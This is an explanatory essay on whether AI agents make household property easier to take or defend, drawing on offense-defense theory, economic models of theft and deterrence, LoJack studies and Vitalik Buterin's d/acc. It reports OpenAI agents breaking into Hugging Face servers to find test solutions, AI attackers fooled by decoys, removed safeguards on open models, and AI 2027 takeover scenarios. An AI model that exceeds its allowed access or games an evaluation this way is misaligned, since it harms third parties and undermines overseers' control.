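# Does AI make property easier to take or easier to defend?

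## How property is taken and protected, and what AI changes

The security of a person's property depends largely on how much money and effort are needed to take it and to protect it. Until recently, people did nearly all of the work on both sides. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, can now do a growing share of it, including searching software for weaknesses, writing convincing messages, drafting legal claims and watching accounts for odd payments. People disagree about whether this makes property easier to take or easier to defend, and the answer may differ by kind of property.

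A household might own a house, a bank balance, some shares and a crypto wallet (the software or device that holds the secret keys to digital money). Someone could take any of these through hacking, fraud, force or legal exploitation, which means using courts, contracts and official procedures to get property without a fair claim to it. Here, "seizure" means any transfer of property against the owner's interest by one of these four routes.

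| Asset | Hacking | Fraud | Legal exploitation | Force | What protects it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | A false entry in the land registry's computers | A forged deed, or a sham loan against the house | A baseless claim on the title, or an inflated debt | Occupation by armed people, or confiscation by a state | Locks, the title registry, courts, police |
| Bank balance | Entry to the account with a stolen password | A caller who persuades the owner to send money | A court order won because the owner never answered the claim | Robbery under threat | Passwords, the bank's checks and refunds, police |
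| Shares | Entry to the brokerage account | A sham investment, or a forged order to sell | A new share issue that shrinks a small holder's stake | Confiscation by a state | The broker's records, the share register, company law |
| Crypto wallet | Theft of the secret key | A sham exchange or app | A claim that compels the owner to hand over the key | Threats against the owner | The key itself, and the owner's care |

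The house is the hardest of these to steal. A burglar can take the contents, but taking ownership of the building requires a false entry in the title registry, the public record of who owns which land, and a court can often strike that entry out later. Shares also exist as entries in somebody's records. Banks hold back payments that look wrong and sometimes refund the victim. The wallet has almost none of these protections. Whoever holds the key can send the money, and ordinarily no bank or registrar can send it back. Its owner therefore depends almost entirely on keeping the thief out, while the owner of a house can also rely on institutions that undo a theft or punish it. Punishment works mainly through deterrence, which means making an attack unprofitable so that nobody tries it.

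Owners rely on others for most of this protection. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the defender and the target of an attack are often different parties. One company writes the antivirus program, another absorbs floods of hostile traffic, and software developers issue patches, which fix vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). A household picks a lock and a password and leaves nearly everything else to its bank, its broker and the state. So installing a cheap AI defense may do little for a family if its bank's systems stay weak.

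### Jervis's two questions

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. If a thief's extra dollar forces the owner to spend three dollars to be as safe as before, offense has the advantage; if ten cents will do, defense has it. (Economic models express this as a ratio, θ, the number of units of defense that one unit of attack offsets.)

The idea comes from the study of war. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states that want only to keep what they have still arm against each other, and sometimes fight, because the steps one state takes for its own safety often make its neighbors less safe. He argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive means from defensive ones.

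To judge whether attack or defense has the advantage, Jervis asked which gets more from each dollar spent, and whether a state does better to strike first or to wait with the forces it already has. Misjudging this can do great harm. Before the First World War, most decision makers thought attack would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. For land war, Lohn gives the rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's force. In computing, many people believe attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus, and the cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that Lohn and others collected in earlier work differ by a factor of about a million.

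Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones also matters. A fort can't be used to invade another country, so a state that builds forts makes itself safer without frightening anyone much, while an aggressor reveals itself by buying offensive weapons instead. Jervis thought the worst case was one where offense has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike, because peaceful states then acquire the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to use them early. He called the situation "doubly stable" when defense has the advantage and the weapons differ. Peaceful states can usually still coexist when the weapons look alike, provided defense has the advantage. If offense has the advantage but the weapons differ, attack remains possible, but the victim gets some warning.

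Household property has long been fairly close to the doubly stable case, at least in that defensive tools are easy to tell from offensive ones. Door locks and title registries cannot be used to rob the neighbors. AI tools that find software flaws are harder to classify, which is why people call them dual-use. An agent that searches a bank's software for vulnerabilities does the same work whether the bank's engineers or a thief runs it. The difference comes afterwards, when the engineers write a patch or the thief writes an exploit (a working way to use the flaw).

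When defenders use AI to find security flaws, attackers can soon exploit the same flaws. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that security firms used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. After the flaws became public on October 21, 2026, the web security firm Cloudflare saw hacking attempts surge into the millions. It is not clear whether those attempts used AI.

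The same problem extends beyond software. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) consulted experts on scams, child safety, elections and other subjects, and those in every field said generative AI can strengthen both sides. This is expert opinion from one group in each of only four places, so it supports the claim that AI can help both attackers and defenders, but not any claim about who gains more.

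Attack and defense can differ in difficulty even when the same tool is used for both. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared several agent systems on paired attack and defense tasks, using 209 publicly known vulnerabilities in how programs handle memory, along with cryptographic challenges. Later tests found failures in the repairs that the initial checks had missed. Defenders may trust a faulty patch for some time, while attackers know at once whether an exploit works.

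Governments find it hard to regulate AI that helps both attackers and defenders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review advised by nominees from more than 30 countries, that a rule strict enough to stop AI systems from answering hackers' requests can also hamper the people who defend against hackers. Some uses of AI in security avoid this problem. They also describe an American government project to translate old code into a programming language that eliminates memory errors as a class, which helps thieves very little. Jervis's question of whether the means of attack can be told apart from the means of defence therefore has a mixed answer for AI, because searching for flaws helps whoever does it, but removing whole classes of flaws mostly helps owners.

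### Cheap attacks, profitable theft and lost wealth

The claim that AI favors attackers can mean that each attempt now costs less, that theft is profitable, or that owners will lose most of what they have. People often treat these as the same claim, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A cheaper attempt at theft can still lose money. Theft is profitable only above the break-even point, where the thief's expected gain equals the cost of the attempt plus the expected penalty, and a cheaper attempt changes only one of those quantities. A thief who breaks into a system also has more to do before making money. The Straits Times describes a test of ten leading AI models by the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity. All ten got into the test system, which the firm called a trivial task, but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently.

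Attackers have also lacked labor. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that more vulnerabilities exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, finding another flaw did not necessarily lead to another theft. AI agents supply labor, so this limit may protect property less in the future. The early evidence is ambiguous. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Victims can take a long time to notice a break-in, so a few months without an observed rise are weak evidence that attacks have not increased.

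Even where theft is profitable, owners may keep nearly all their property. Shoplifting is profitable for some thieves, but shops stay open because the losses are small compared with sales. A household's losses depend on how often thefts succeed, how much each one takes, and how much the household recovers through refunds and courts. One thief who empties a wallet may do more harm than a hundred who each get a card payment that the bank later reverses.

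Protecting property can also leave its owner worse off, even when nothing is stolen. In *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, the Cato Institute, an American think tank, attributes some bank outages of November 2026 to a rapid run of patches for flaws that AI had found. On that account, efforts to protect online banking temporarily cut customers off from it, though the institute thinks the patches probably prevented something worse. Lohn makes a similar point about everyday nuisances, such as having to remember thirty passwords, and doubts that anyone can or should define a single offense-defense balance when the phrase may refer to expense, damage, coercion or inconvenience.

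A shift in advantage toward offense need not make everyone steadily poorer. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. As the advantage shifts toward offense, their welfare first falls and later rises again. This result can't be applied directly to bank accounts, because a household facing an anonymous thief on another continent is in a different position from a state facing another armed state.

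### Aligned agents and an AI economy

An aligned agent is an AI system that tries to do what its user intends. When an owner uses one to protect property, it is a defensive agent. The definition of "aligned" doesn't include other people's interests, so an agent that helps its user steal is also aligned, as is one that files a hundred weak claims against a small landlord because its user hopes a few will go unanswered.

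Developers train their systems to refuse plainly criminal requests, but this safeguard works only while the developer keeps control of the system. Bengio and colleagues explain that no one can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody may download) after its release, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards. Thieves may well have AI agents that carry out their requests.

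Misalignment is a separate danger because a misaligned agent can take other people's property without anyone directing it to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the solutions to a test. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* treats the episode as both proof of offensive ability and a failure to contain an evaluation. An aligned agent would not have done this unless its user had wanted it to.

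Even a perfectly aligned defensive agent could be tricked into handing over its owner's money. The Straits Times reports that the security firm Horizon3 tested 21 AI models as attackers and found that they fell for decoys, such as files of fake login details, 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. That gullibility currently helps defenders, but it would be a serious weakness in an agent that holds a family's passwords and pays its bills. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who manipulate an AI system by feeding it malicious inputs.

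Losing property would do more harm in what some writers call an AI economy, where AI agents do most of the work, trade and protection, and humans live largely from what they own. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but a household in an AI economy that loses its shares and its house may have no wage to rebuild from. It would also have to trust agents to guard things it could not guard itself. Even a low rate of loss would matter a lot if it went on for decades and nothing replaced what was lost.

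### Three views of the balance

One view is that AI can make strong defense cheap enough to give to everyone. This is the hope behind defensive acceleration (d/acc), Vitalik Buterin's program of speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. Another view is that attackers will keep the advantage, partly because, as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues, exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. A third view is that owners are safe whichever side has the advantage, because so many people and agents share an interest in secure property. The last two views could both be true, since attacks could become cheap and small thefts common while most wealth stayed with its owners.

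Broad reviews of the evidence have not settled whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, asked how AI might change each, and concluded that the field has too many aspects for a single answer. Bengio and colleagues also consider the outcome uncertain. They say it depends partly on future decisions about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards AI tools must meet. They add that reports of attacks are seldom enough to say with confidence how much of a trend AI has caused.

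Their evidence stops before December 2025, when they knew of no real attack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from start to finish without people. The nearest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, from Khaama Press, relays a Google report of November 16, 2026, in which analysts said they had for the first time identified attackers using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities with no human involvement. Google has a commercial interest in this finding because it announced an AI defense product in response, and its chief analyst said that the attackers were mostly using known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. Still, if the finding is right, attackers need less human labor per attempt than they did a year earlier, though that doesn't show how much money they made.

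## What economic models say about theft and protection

Cheaper labor for attackers matters to an owner mainly when it makes an unprofitable theft profitable. A theft breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the value the thief can keep equals the cost of the attempt plus the expected penalty.

Suppose an account holds $10,000, an attempt to empty it succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the thief keeps half the money after the cost of moving it secretly. Each attempt then brings in $100 on average (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5). If an attempt takes $300 worth of a person's time, the thief loses money. If software does the same work for $5, the thief makes an average of $95 per attempt. A defense that cuts the success rate to 0.04 percent, or one attempt in 2,500, lowers the average take to $2, so the thief loses money even with the software. These figures are invented, but researchers have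 measured real ones for some automated thefts of digital money.

The same condition gives the smallest account worth attacking. If each attempt costs $300, the thief needs an account of more than $30,000, but at $5 per attempt, any account above $500 is worth attacking. A family with $10,000 in the bank may have been safe only because it wasn't worth a thief's time, so it can become a target when the cost of an attempt falls, even if its bank's security is unchanged.

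Penalties could still deter some of the thefts that automation makes cheaper to attempt. A 0.1 percent chance of a punishment that the thief would pay $100,000 to avoid adds $100 to the expected cost of every attempt, which is enough to deter a $5 theft. Automation doesn't make prison any less unpleasant for the thief. But the police have to be able to find and arrest the thief, and for someone on another continent the expected penalty may be close to zero. Before automation, the cost of the work was most of what deterred that thief.

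Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, models a car thief who weighs the price a dealer in stolen cars will pay, the chance of failing, the loss from going to jail, and the cost of finding and taking the car. In the model, each further theft costs more than the last because thieves take the easiest cars first. This rising cost limits theft, and software that searches thousands of accounts at once might weaken that limit.

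Averages can also make a low success rate look safer than it is. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, a thief who makes 35 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of emptying the account, at a total cost of $175. Real attempts are often not independent, since a thief who fails against a good login check will probably fail against it again.

### Deterring theft or putting up with it

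The break-even condition takes the success rate as given, but owners and thieves both spend money to change it. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) modeled an economy in which people can put resources into production, offensive weapons or fortifications. They were especially interested in what they called a nonaggressive equilibrium, where nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all property is fully secure.

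A much simplified version without production shows how this can happen. An owner has property worth V and spends D on defense. A thief sees the defense, then chooses an amount A to spend on attack. The owner keeps the share D/(D + θA), where θ is the attack-effectiveness ratio. If θ is 1 and both spend the same amount, each ends up with half the property. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, use a formula of the same shape for the share of output that producers keep from predators, but the results below come from the simplified version.

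The thief keeps spending on attack as long as another dollar brings in more than a dollar of property. If the owner has spent D on defense, the thief's first dollar brings in about θV/D. When D equals θV, even that first dollar only breaks even, so the thief doesn't attack.

The owner does best to spend θV and lose nothing to theft when θ is 1/2 or lower. If the owner spends a smaller amount D, the thief's best response leaves the owner with the share √(D/(θV)) of the property. The owner then has √(VD/θ) − D after paying for defense, which is largest when D is V/(4θ). That amount is less than θV, the cost of full deterrence, only if θ is above 1/2. In that case, the owner spends V/(4θ), keeps the share 1/(2θ), and has V/(4θ) left after paying for defense.

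For property worth 100:

| θ | Owner spends | Thief spends | Thief takes | Owner's net | Thief's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 75 | 12.5 | 56.25 |

When θ is 0.5, the owner suffers no theft but is only half as rich as in a world without thieves. Crime statistics would not show this loss. The owner spends less on defense when θ is 1 than when it is 0.5, because they have given up on stopping every theft. A falling security budget can therefore be a sign that an owner is worse off.

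*Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models how deterring a rival family of predators affects a family's capital accumulation over generations. At first, the owners tolerate some predation. Eventually their property becomes so insecure that they do better to build enough fortifications to deter the predators. The generations that do so are no longer robbed, but they accumulate capital more slowly than earlier generations did.

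Tolerating theft can be sensible too. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, people choose between producing and preying on producers, and those with more resources decide together how much everyone will guard. This richer group deters predation when poor people are numerous but not much poorer than they are. If there are few poor people, predators take little, so guarding against them isn't worthwhile. If the poor can earn very little from production, deterring them takes a great deal of guarding. Thieves give up what they could have earned honestly, so policies that raise honest earnings also help protect property.

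Waste can be greatest in the middle of the range. In the simplified model, the two sides' combined spending peaks at about 56 when θ is 2/3, then falls. Bressler and colleagues similarly found that when the offensive advantage is intermediate, states need large armies to deter attack and still fight large wars when deterrence fails. Unlike those states, the owner in the simplified model gains nothing when conflict becomes cheaper, and the owner's net falls from each row of the table to the next.

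These results depend on the owner moving first. In *Economics of Conflict* (2007), Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas describe a contest in which two equal rivals simultaneously decide how much to arm. Peace is impossible in this model because, if neither side armed, either could take everything with a single gun. When weapons are most effective, the rivals spend half of the contested resource on fighting over it and then split the prize evenly. Both would gain from an agreement to disarm if they could trust it. If the owner and the thief in the simplified model also choose at the same time, the thief always attacks, and an owner facing a θ of 0.1 ends up with about 83 instead of 90.

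A defender can move first more easily with protection that thieves can see before deciding whether to attack. A burglar can see a wall and go elsewhere, but a thief may have to attack a bank to find out how well it monitors its accounts. Good software that nobody can observe still stops thefts, but it may not deter many attempts.

### When attack and defense both get cheaper

If AI makes a unit of attack and a unit of defense both ten times cheaper, the ratio of their costs stays the same, so neither the numbers in the table nor the owner's share changes in this model. If only attack gets ten times cheaper, a θ of 0.1 becomes a θ of 1, and the owner's net falls from 90 to 25.

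This result leaves out the fixed cost F that a thief incurs before an attack can begin, such as the time spent studying a target. An owner whose property is worth less than F needs no defense. If the property is worth more than F, the spending needed to deter an attack falls from θV to θ(√V − √F)², because the thief must also recover the fixed cost.

If property is worth 100, θ is 1 and the thief's fixed cost is 36, the owner can deter theft by spending 16 and has 84 left. If the fixed cost falls to 9, deterrence costs 49 and leaves 51. If it falls to 1, full deterrence costs so much that the owner goes back to spending 25, loses half the property and ends up with 25. Attack is equally effective per dollar in all three cases. The owner ends up with less because AI has reduced the fixed cost that helped deter the thief.

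A fall in the fixed costs of attack should therefore hurt small and middling owners more than large ones, since large fortunes were already worth attacking. Defense has fixed costs as well, and a household that could never afford a security specialist might gain from an AI agent that does the same work for a few dollars. Without real prices, the model can't be used to determine whether the fall in attack costs or the fall in defense costs matters more.

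### Filling the gaps

In the simplified model, only the ratio of attack to defense matters, so a small contest turns out the same way as a large one with the same ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) question this assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Common definitions of the balance imply that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million just beats $2 million. But a wall along half a border can be nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so doubling its length could more than double its value.

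They apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some of them at random. The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attackers find, multiplied by the fraction of flaws the defenders miss. If each side finds two flaws, the expected number is 1.6. If each finds five, it rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

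When attackers and defenders increase their effort equally, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever a defender can fully protect every weak point by spending enough, but leaves gaps by spending less, and an attacker needs at least one gap to succeed. For example, once the owner has secured a house's two doors and six windows, a burglar gains little from trying them more often.

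Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense works this way. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, and a ship probably can't surround itself with enough of them to leave no gaps. In their model, if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many hit the ship. Scam messages might resemble missiles more than they resemble software flaws. If a filter stops 90 percent of scams, ten out of 100 messages reach the owner. If scammers send 1,000, then 100 reach the owner, even though the filter blocks ten times as many. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that deceive people to later research.

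They think automated searches for software flaws have an ambiguous short-term effect. More searching helps attackers at first, but automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favor the defender. In the long run, defense should win if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

This argument is weakest for the period between finding a flaw and fixing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but the surge of attempts against PHP sites came after defenders had found the flaws. Their model also has only one round, so it can't show attackers using a flaw while owners are slow to install the patch. They suspect that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

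### Attackers who adapt

In the models discussed so far, a unit of defense keeps its value however the attacker responds. Bono (2026) drops that assumption in *The Adversarial Discount*. In this model, the attacker uses AI both to strengthen attacks and to make the defender's existing tools less effective. For example, attackers invest in avoiding detection when a bank gets good at detecting intruders, and they flood its staff with false alarms when the staff get good at sorting real ones from false ones. The adversarial discount is the fraction of a defense's effectiveness that attackers remove in this way.

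In an example with invented numbers, a break-in succeeds 10 percent of the time when neither side uses AI, and the defender's AI cuts this to about 1.1 percent. If the attacker then adopts AI that doubles the strength of the attack, the success rate rises to 2.2 percent under Bono's formula. If the attacker's AI also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the rate rises to 3.9 percent, which is still much lower than the 10 percent without AI.

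The discount also means that spending on defense gives the attacker more reason to spend, because there is more defense to wear down. Defenders could attack their own systems with AI and fix whatever they find, but Bono thinks this would help only partly. An attacker can use a discovery immediately, while a defender has to change a working system without breaking it.

Much of the paper is about owners with several places to defend, such as email, a payment system and staff laptops. Bono compares how much one more unit of attack and one more unit of defense change the risk. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio between them is

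R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀ × s × (1 + γ(N − 1))).

Attack has the larger effect when R₀ is above 1. Here α is how much AI adds to attack, δ₀ is how effective the defender's AI is, s is the breadth of the warning signals that AI can use, and N is the number of places to defend. The exponent ρ is 1 when a fixed amount of attention is divided among all the places, and 0 when attention grows with their number. γ measures how much a warning in one place helps detection in the others, from 0 for no help to 1 for complete sharing.

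Suppose R₀ is 0.5 when there is only one place to defend, so defense has the advantage. With ten places, R₀ rises to 5 if attention is divided among them and warnings aren't shared. If warnings are shared but are half as useful elsewhere as where they first appeared, R₀ is about 0.9, and with complete sharing it returns to 0.5. Under these assumptions, sharing warnings helps more than buying a somewhat better alarm.

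Bono says complete sharing of warnings removes the attacker's advantage from having more places to attack. That is true of R₀, but the owner's total risk still grows with the number of places. If each of ten places has an independent 1 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one is almost 10 percent. Bono also treats the places as identical and leaves out the cost of sharing warnings. Sharing helps less when a thief enters through a compromised supplier, because it can reveal what the thief does afterwards but can't stop the breach from spreading to the supplier's customers.

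Sharing could still discourage complex attacks. An attack that moves through email, payments and laptops leaves traces in all of them, and a defender who puts the traces together is more likely to detect it. Bono shows that, under certain conditions, enough sharing makes simple attacks more profitable than complex ones. Thieves after a very valuable target would probably switch to a simple attack rather than give up.

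The results so far concern one defender. Bono also argues, without a formal derivation, that a population of owners would spend too much on private protection and too little on sharing warnings. Private protection works partly by diverting thieves to other owners. A shared warning helps everyone who receives it, but the owner who shares it gets only a small part of the benefit. A household can't learn much from its own five accounts, whereas banks and large software companies can collect signals from millions.

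### Thieves who go next door

Car theft provides some evidence about whether protection sends thieves elsewhere. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that the company can switch on after a theft to help the police find the car. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), contrast it with barbed wire and deadbolts, which thieves can see and avoid by choosing an unprotected neighbor. Thieves have to worry about every car because nothing on the outside shows which ones have LoJack.

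Auto theft fell by 50 percent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 percent in Newark and by almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Ayres and Levitt. These are total declines, so other causes may account for part of them. Only around 2 percent of cars had LoJack in the places Ayres and Levitt studied. Gonzalez-Navarro reports that they estimated the benefit to other people at about ten times the benefit to the buyer. Car owners have little reason to pay for other people's benefit, so too few of them buy the device.

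LoJack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain new models in certain states and advertised this, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, published by Gonzalez-Navarro in 2013, found that theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent. For every 100 thefts prevented among these cars, about 18 moved to the same models in states without LoJack. In a 2008 working paper, he had concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighboring states, so the estimate of displacement seems sensitive to the analysis. Even with the larger estimate, total theft fell somewhat.

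The same device therefore helped other car owners in one country and harmed some of them in another, depending on whether thieves could tell which cars had it. The decoy files that fooled AI attackers in Horizon3's tests could act like hidden LoJacks. If thieves know that many accounts contain fake login details but not which ones, every stolen login is worth less to them, even those from owners who set up no decoys. A badge announcing that an account has an AI guard would work more like Ford's advertising, because thieves could tell which accounts were protected and target others.

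Diversion could well be greater online. A car thief in Mexico who moves to the next state has to travel there and find a buyer, while an automated attacker can switch from one bank's customers to another's with almost no effort. Private defense would then benefit society less, although each owner would have even more reason to buy it.

The LoJack results also qualify the advantage of moving first, because an owner who can't show a thief any protection may still benefit from deterrence if thieves know that protection is common. Hiding which owners have it is useful, but most of the deterrent effect is lost if thieves don't know that anyone does.

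### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a measured value of θ for houses, bank accounts or shares. In these models, θ is also the same for every owner facing the same attacker unless someone specifies otherwise, although it might be higher for owners with weaker agents. θ could also change during a contest as each side learns, but only Bono's model allows for this, and only partly.

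A thief who makes 10,000 attempts will get close to the average yield, but a household has one house and perhaps one pension, and losing either could ruin it even if the average loss across all households is tiny. People buy insurance for this reason, and they might reasonably spend more on defense than is optimal in the simplified model.

Most of the models also describe a single contest, after which an owner might have 90 left out of 100. If the owner lost a tenth of the remaining property every year, with no new income, about 35 would be left after ten years. Returns on investment might cover the loss, so economic growth matters as much as θ does.

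Economic models of theft and protection include refunds and courts only indirectly, as a reduction in what thieves can keep or an increase in the expected penalty. For a household, a bank that returns stolen money may matter more than any parameter in the modeled contest between thief and owner. The models also tend to assume that owners pay for their own defense, but most households leave defense largely to others.

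In Grossman and Kim's 1996 model, everyone is willing to steal when stealing pays better than work. Many people wouldn't steal even then, so property is safer than the model implies. But some attackers don't care about profit. For example, making theft unprofitable would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

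## The case that defense can be made cheap and given to everyone

Most households depend on defenses that banks, software companies and governments provide, so they may gain more from improvements to those defenses than from anything they could buy themselves. Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a program for producing such improvements and spreading them widely. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the essay was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but he thinks people have to choose which technologies to speed up, because the pursuit of profit won't reliably lead to the right ones.

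Buterin developed the idea in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) and "Balance of power" (December 2025). These essays are mostly about catastrophes such as pandemics, war and AI takeover. They touch on property only occasionally, mainly when discussing digital money and tools that warn people about scams. Applying his argument to houses, shares and bank accounts is an inference, and some steps of the argument carry over better than others.

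### Easy defense and free institutions

Buterin thinks free institutions do best when defense is easy. His main example in *My techno-optimism* is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major decisions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to good political strategy and partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. He finds the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy. These examples are suggestive at best, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and has not developed similarly free institutions.

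The mechanism proposed in *d/acc* is more persuasive than the geography. When attack is easy, people need a protector, and whoever takes the job may never give up the power it brings. *d/acc* predicts that places where defense is hard will probably go through a war of all against all and end up ruled by the strongest. It therefore calls for technologies that favor defense without giving more power to a central authority.

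He explains what goes wrong if people drop any part of the program. Spreading powerful technology without favoring defense leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to a would-be protector. Central control can make people safer for a while, but the central authority is often dangerous itself. Slowing all technology gives up enormous benefits and gives an advantage to whoever cheats.

Buterin admires places where voluntary trade is easy and involuntary invasion is hard. Secure property is much the same on a small scale, because the owner can sell it easily and nobody else can take it. He also argues that making the internet more secure reduces governments' need to violate people's privacy to pursue individual hackers.

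Cheap defense doesn't always spread power, though, as one of his own examples shows. The need to filter spam has left a few large providers in control of email and made it very hard to start a new provider or run a private server. Users got protection almost free, but they became more dependent on those companies. Something similar could happen if only a few banks or AI companies offered good protection against theft.

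### When only the attacker gets new powers

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Yet the scenario also has medicine curing cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely install sensors and air filters in buildings.

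In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that there is no contradiction. He imagines that the leading AI companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028. The world then gets many wonderful technologies, but nearly all of them come from AIs working together toward misaligned goals. He accepts that a friendly rival could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack in time, but he doesn't expect such a rival to exist.

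So the two disagree mainly about how concentrated power will be. Ordinary theft looks more like Buterin's picture, because a bank can usually buy AI at least as good as a thief's. People who forecast mass theft can make the mistake he describes if they assume that thieves will have the AI agents of 2030 while banks still use the software of 2025.

### Secure software as the end state

Buterin believes computer security will end up strongly favoring defense, whereas many security professionals think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they come to light. He concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw-finder would find many flaws in the short term. But if developers have such tools too, they can run them on every version of a program before releasing it, so the flaws never reach the public.

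Removing the flaws from software would be an unusually good defense for households, because they wouldn't have to do anything. If a developer spent $10 million doing this for a program with a billion users, the cost would be one cent per user, and a poor family would get the same protection as a rich one.

Searching software for flaws before release also removes the dangerous delay between finding a flaw and fixing it, a delay that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out. It doesn't help with software already in use, which owners still have to patch.

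Buterin's evidence for the trend is weak. He charts a decline in bugs per 1,000 lines of code, but he based the chart on an AI research tool's survey of the subject, and he assumes that developers use the best available security techniques, which many don't. His remarks on existing practice are more useful. Developers increasingly confine programs to a "sandbox", so that a flaw in one program doesn't expose everything else on the machine, and they can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification.

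Digital money offers a rough test, because a successful thief gets the money immediately. Buterin pointed out in *My techno-optimism* that anyone able to hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars of cryptocurrency, yet most of it had gone unstolen for over a decade. This is evidence that good software can protect valuable property against determined thieves. However, thieves did most of their work by hand during that period, and some very large thefts could have happened even though most of the money was not stolen.

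He concedes that two kinds of flaw would survive even with excellent tools. Some arise because human intentions are complicated, and the hard part is working out what the software should do. Others will remain in code that isn't critical to security, because companies will use cheaper programming to add features or cut their budgets before they make that code safer.

Buterin argues that neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive, and he may be right, but both exceptions matter more for property. A banking app may be working exactly as specified when it follows a customer's instructions to send their savings to a swindler. A small landlord's booking system isn't critical to civilization, but a thief who got into it could redirect the rent. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* therefore doesn't address a good deal of ordinary theft.

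Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. Part of his answer is that if millions of superintelligent AIs can't produce code without these flaws, then superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes. This is a good reply to people who predict superintelligence by 2027, but it is little help in judging whether a bank account will be safe while AI is merely very good at programming. The hardware also has to be secure, and Buterin thinks manufacturers will need to make critical components in a way that others can verify.

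### An AI on each person's side

Secure code doesn't protect people from someone who talks them into giving their money away. To guard against this, Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

Buterin's argument comes closest to property when he discusses scams. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, and to tools that check web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He thinks there is a natural market for protecting people from scams. In *My techno-optimism*, he had already called for crypto wallets that explain what a user is about to sign. The wallet MetaMask blocked sites listed in its database of known scams, and Buterin wanted protection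 like this built into every wallet, or even every browser.

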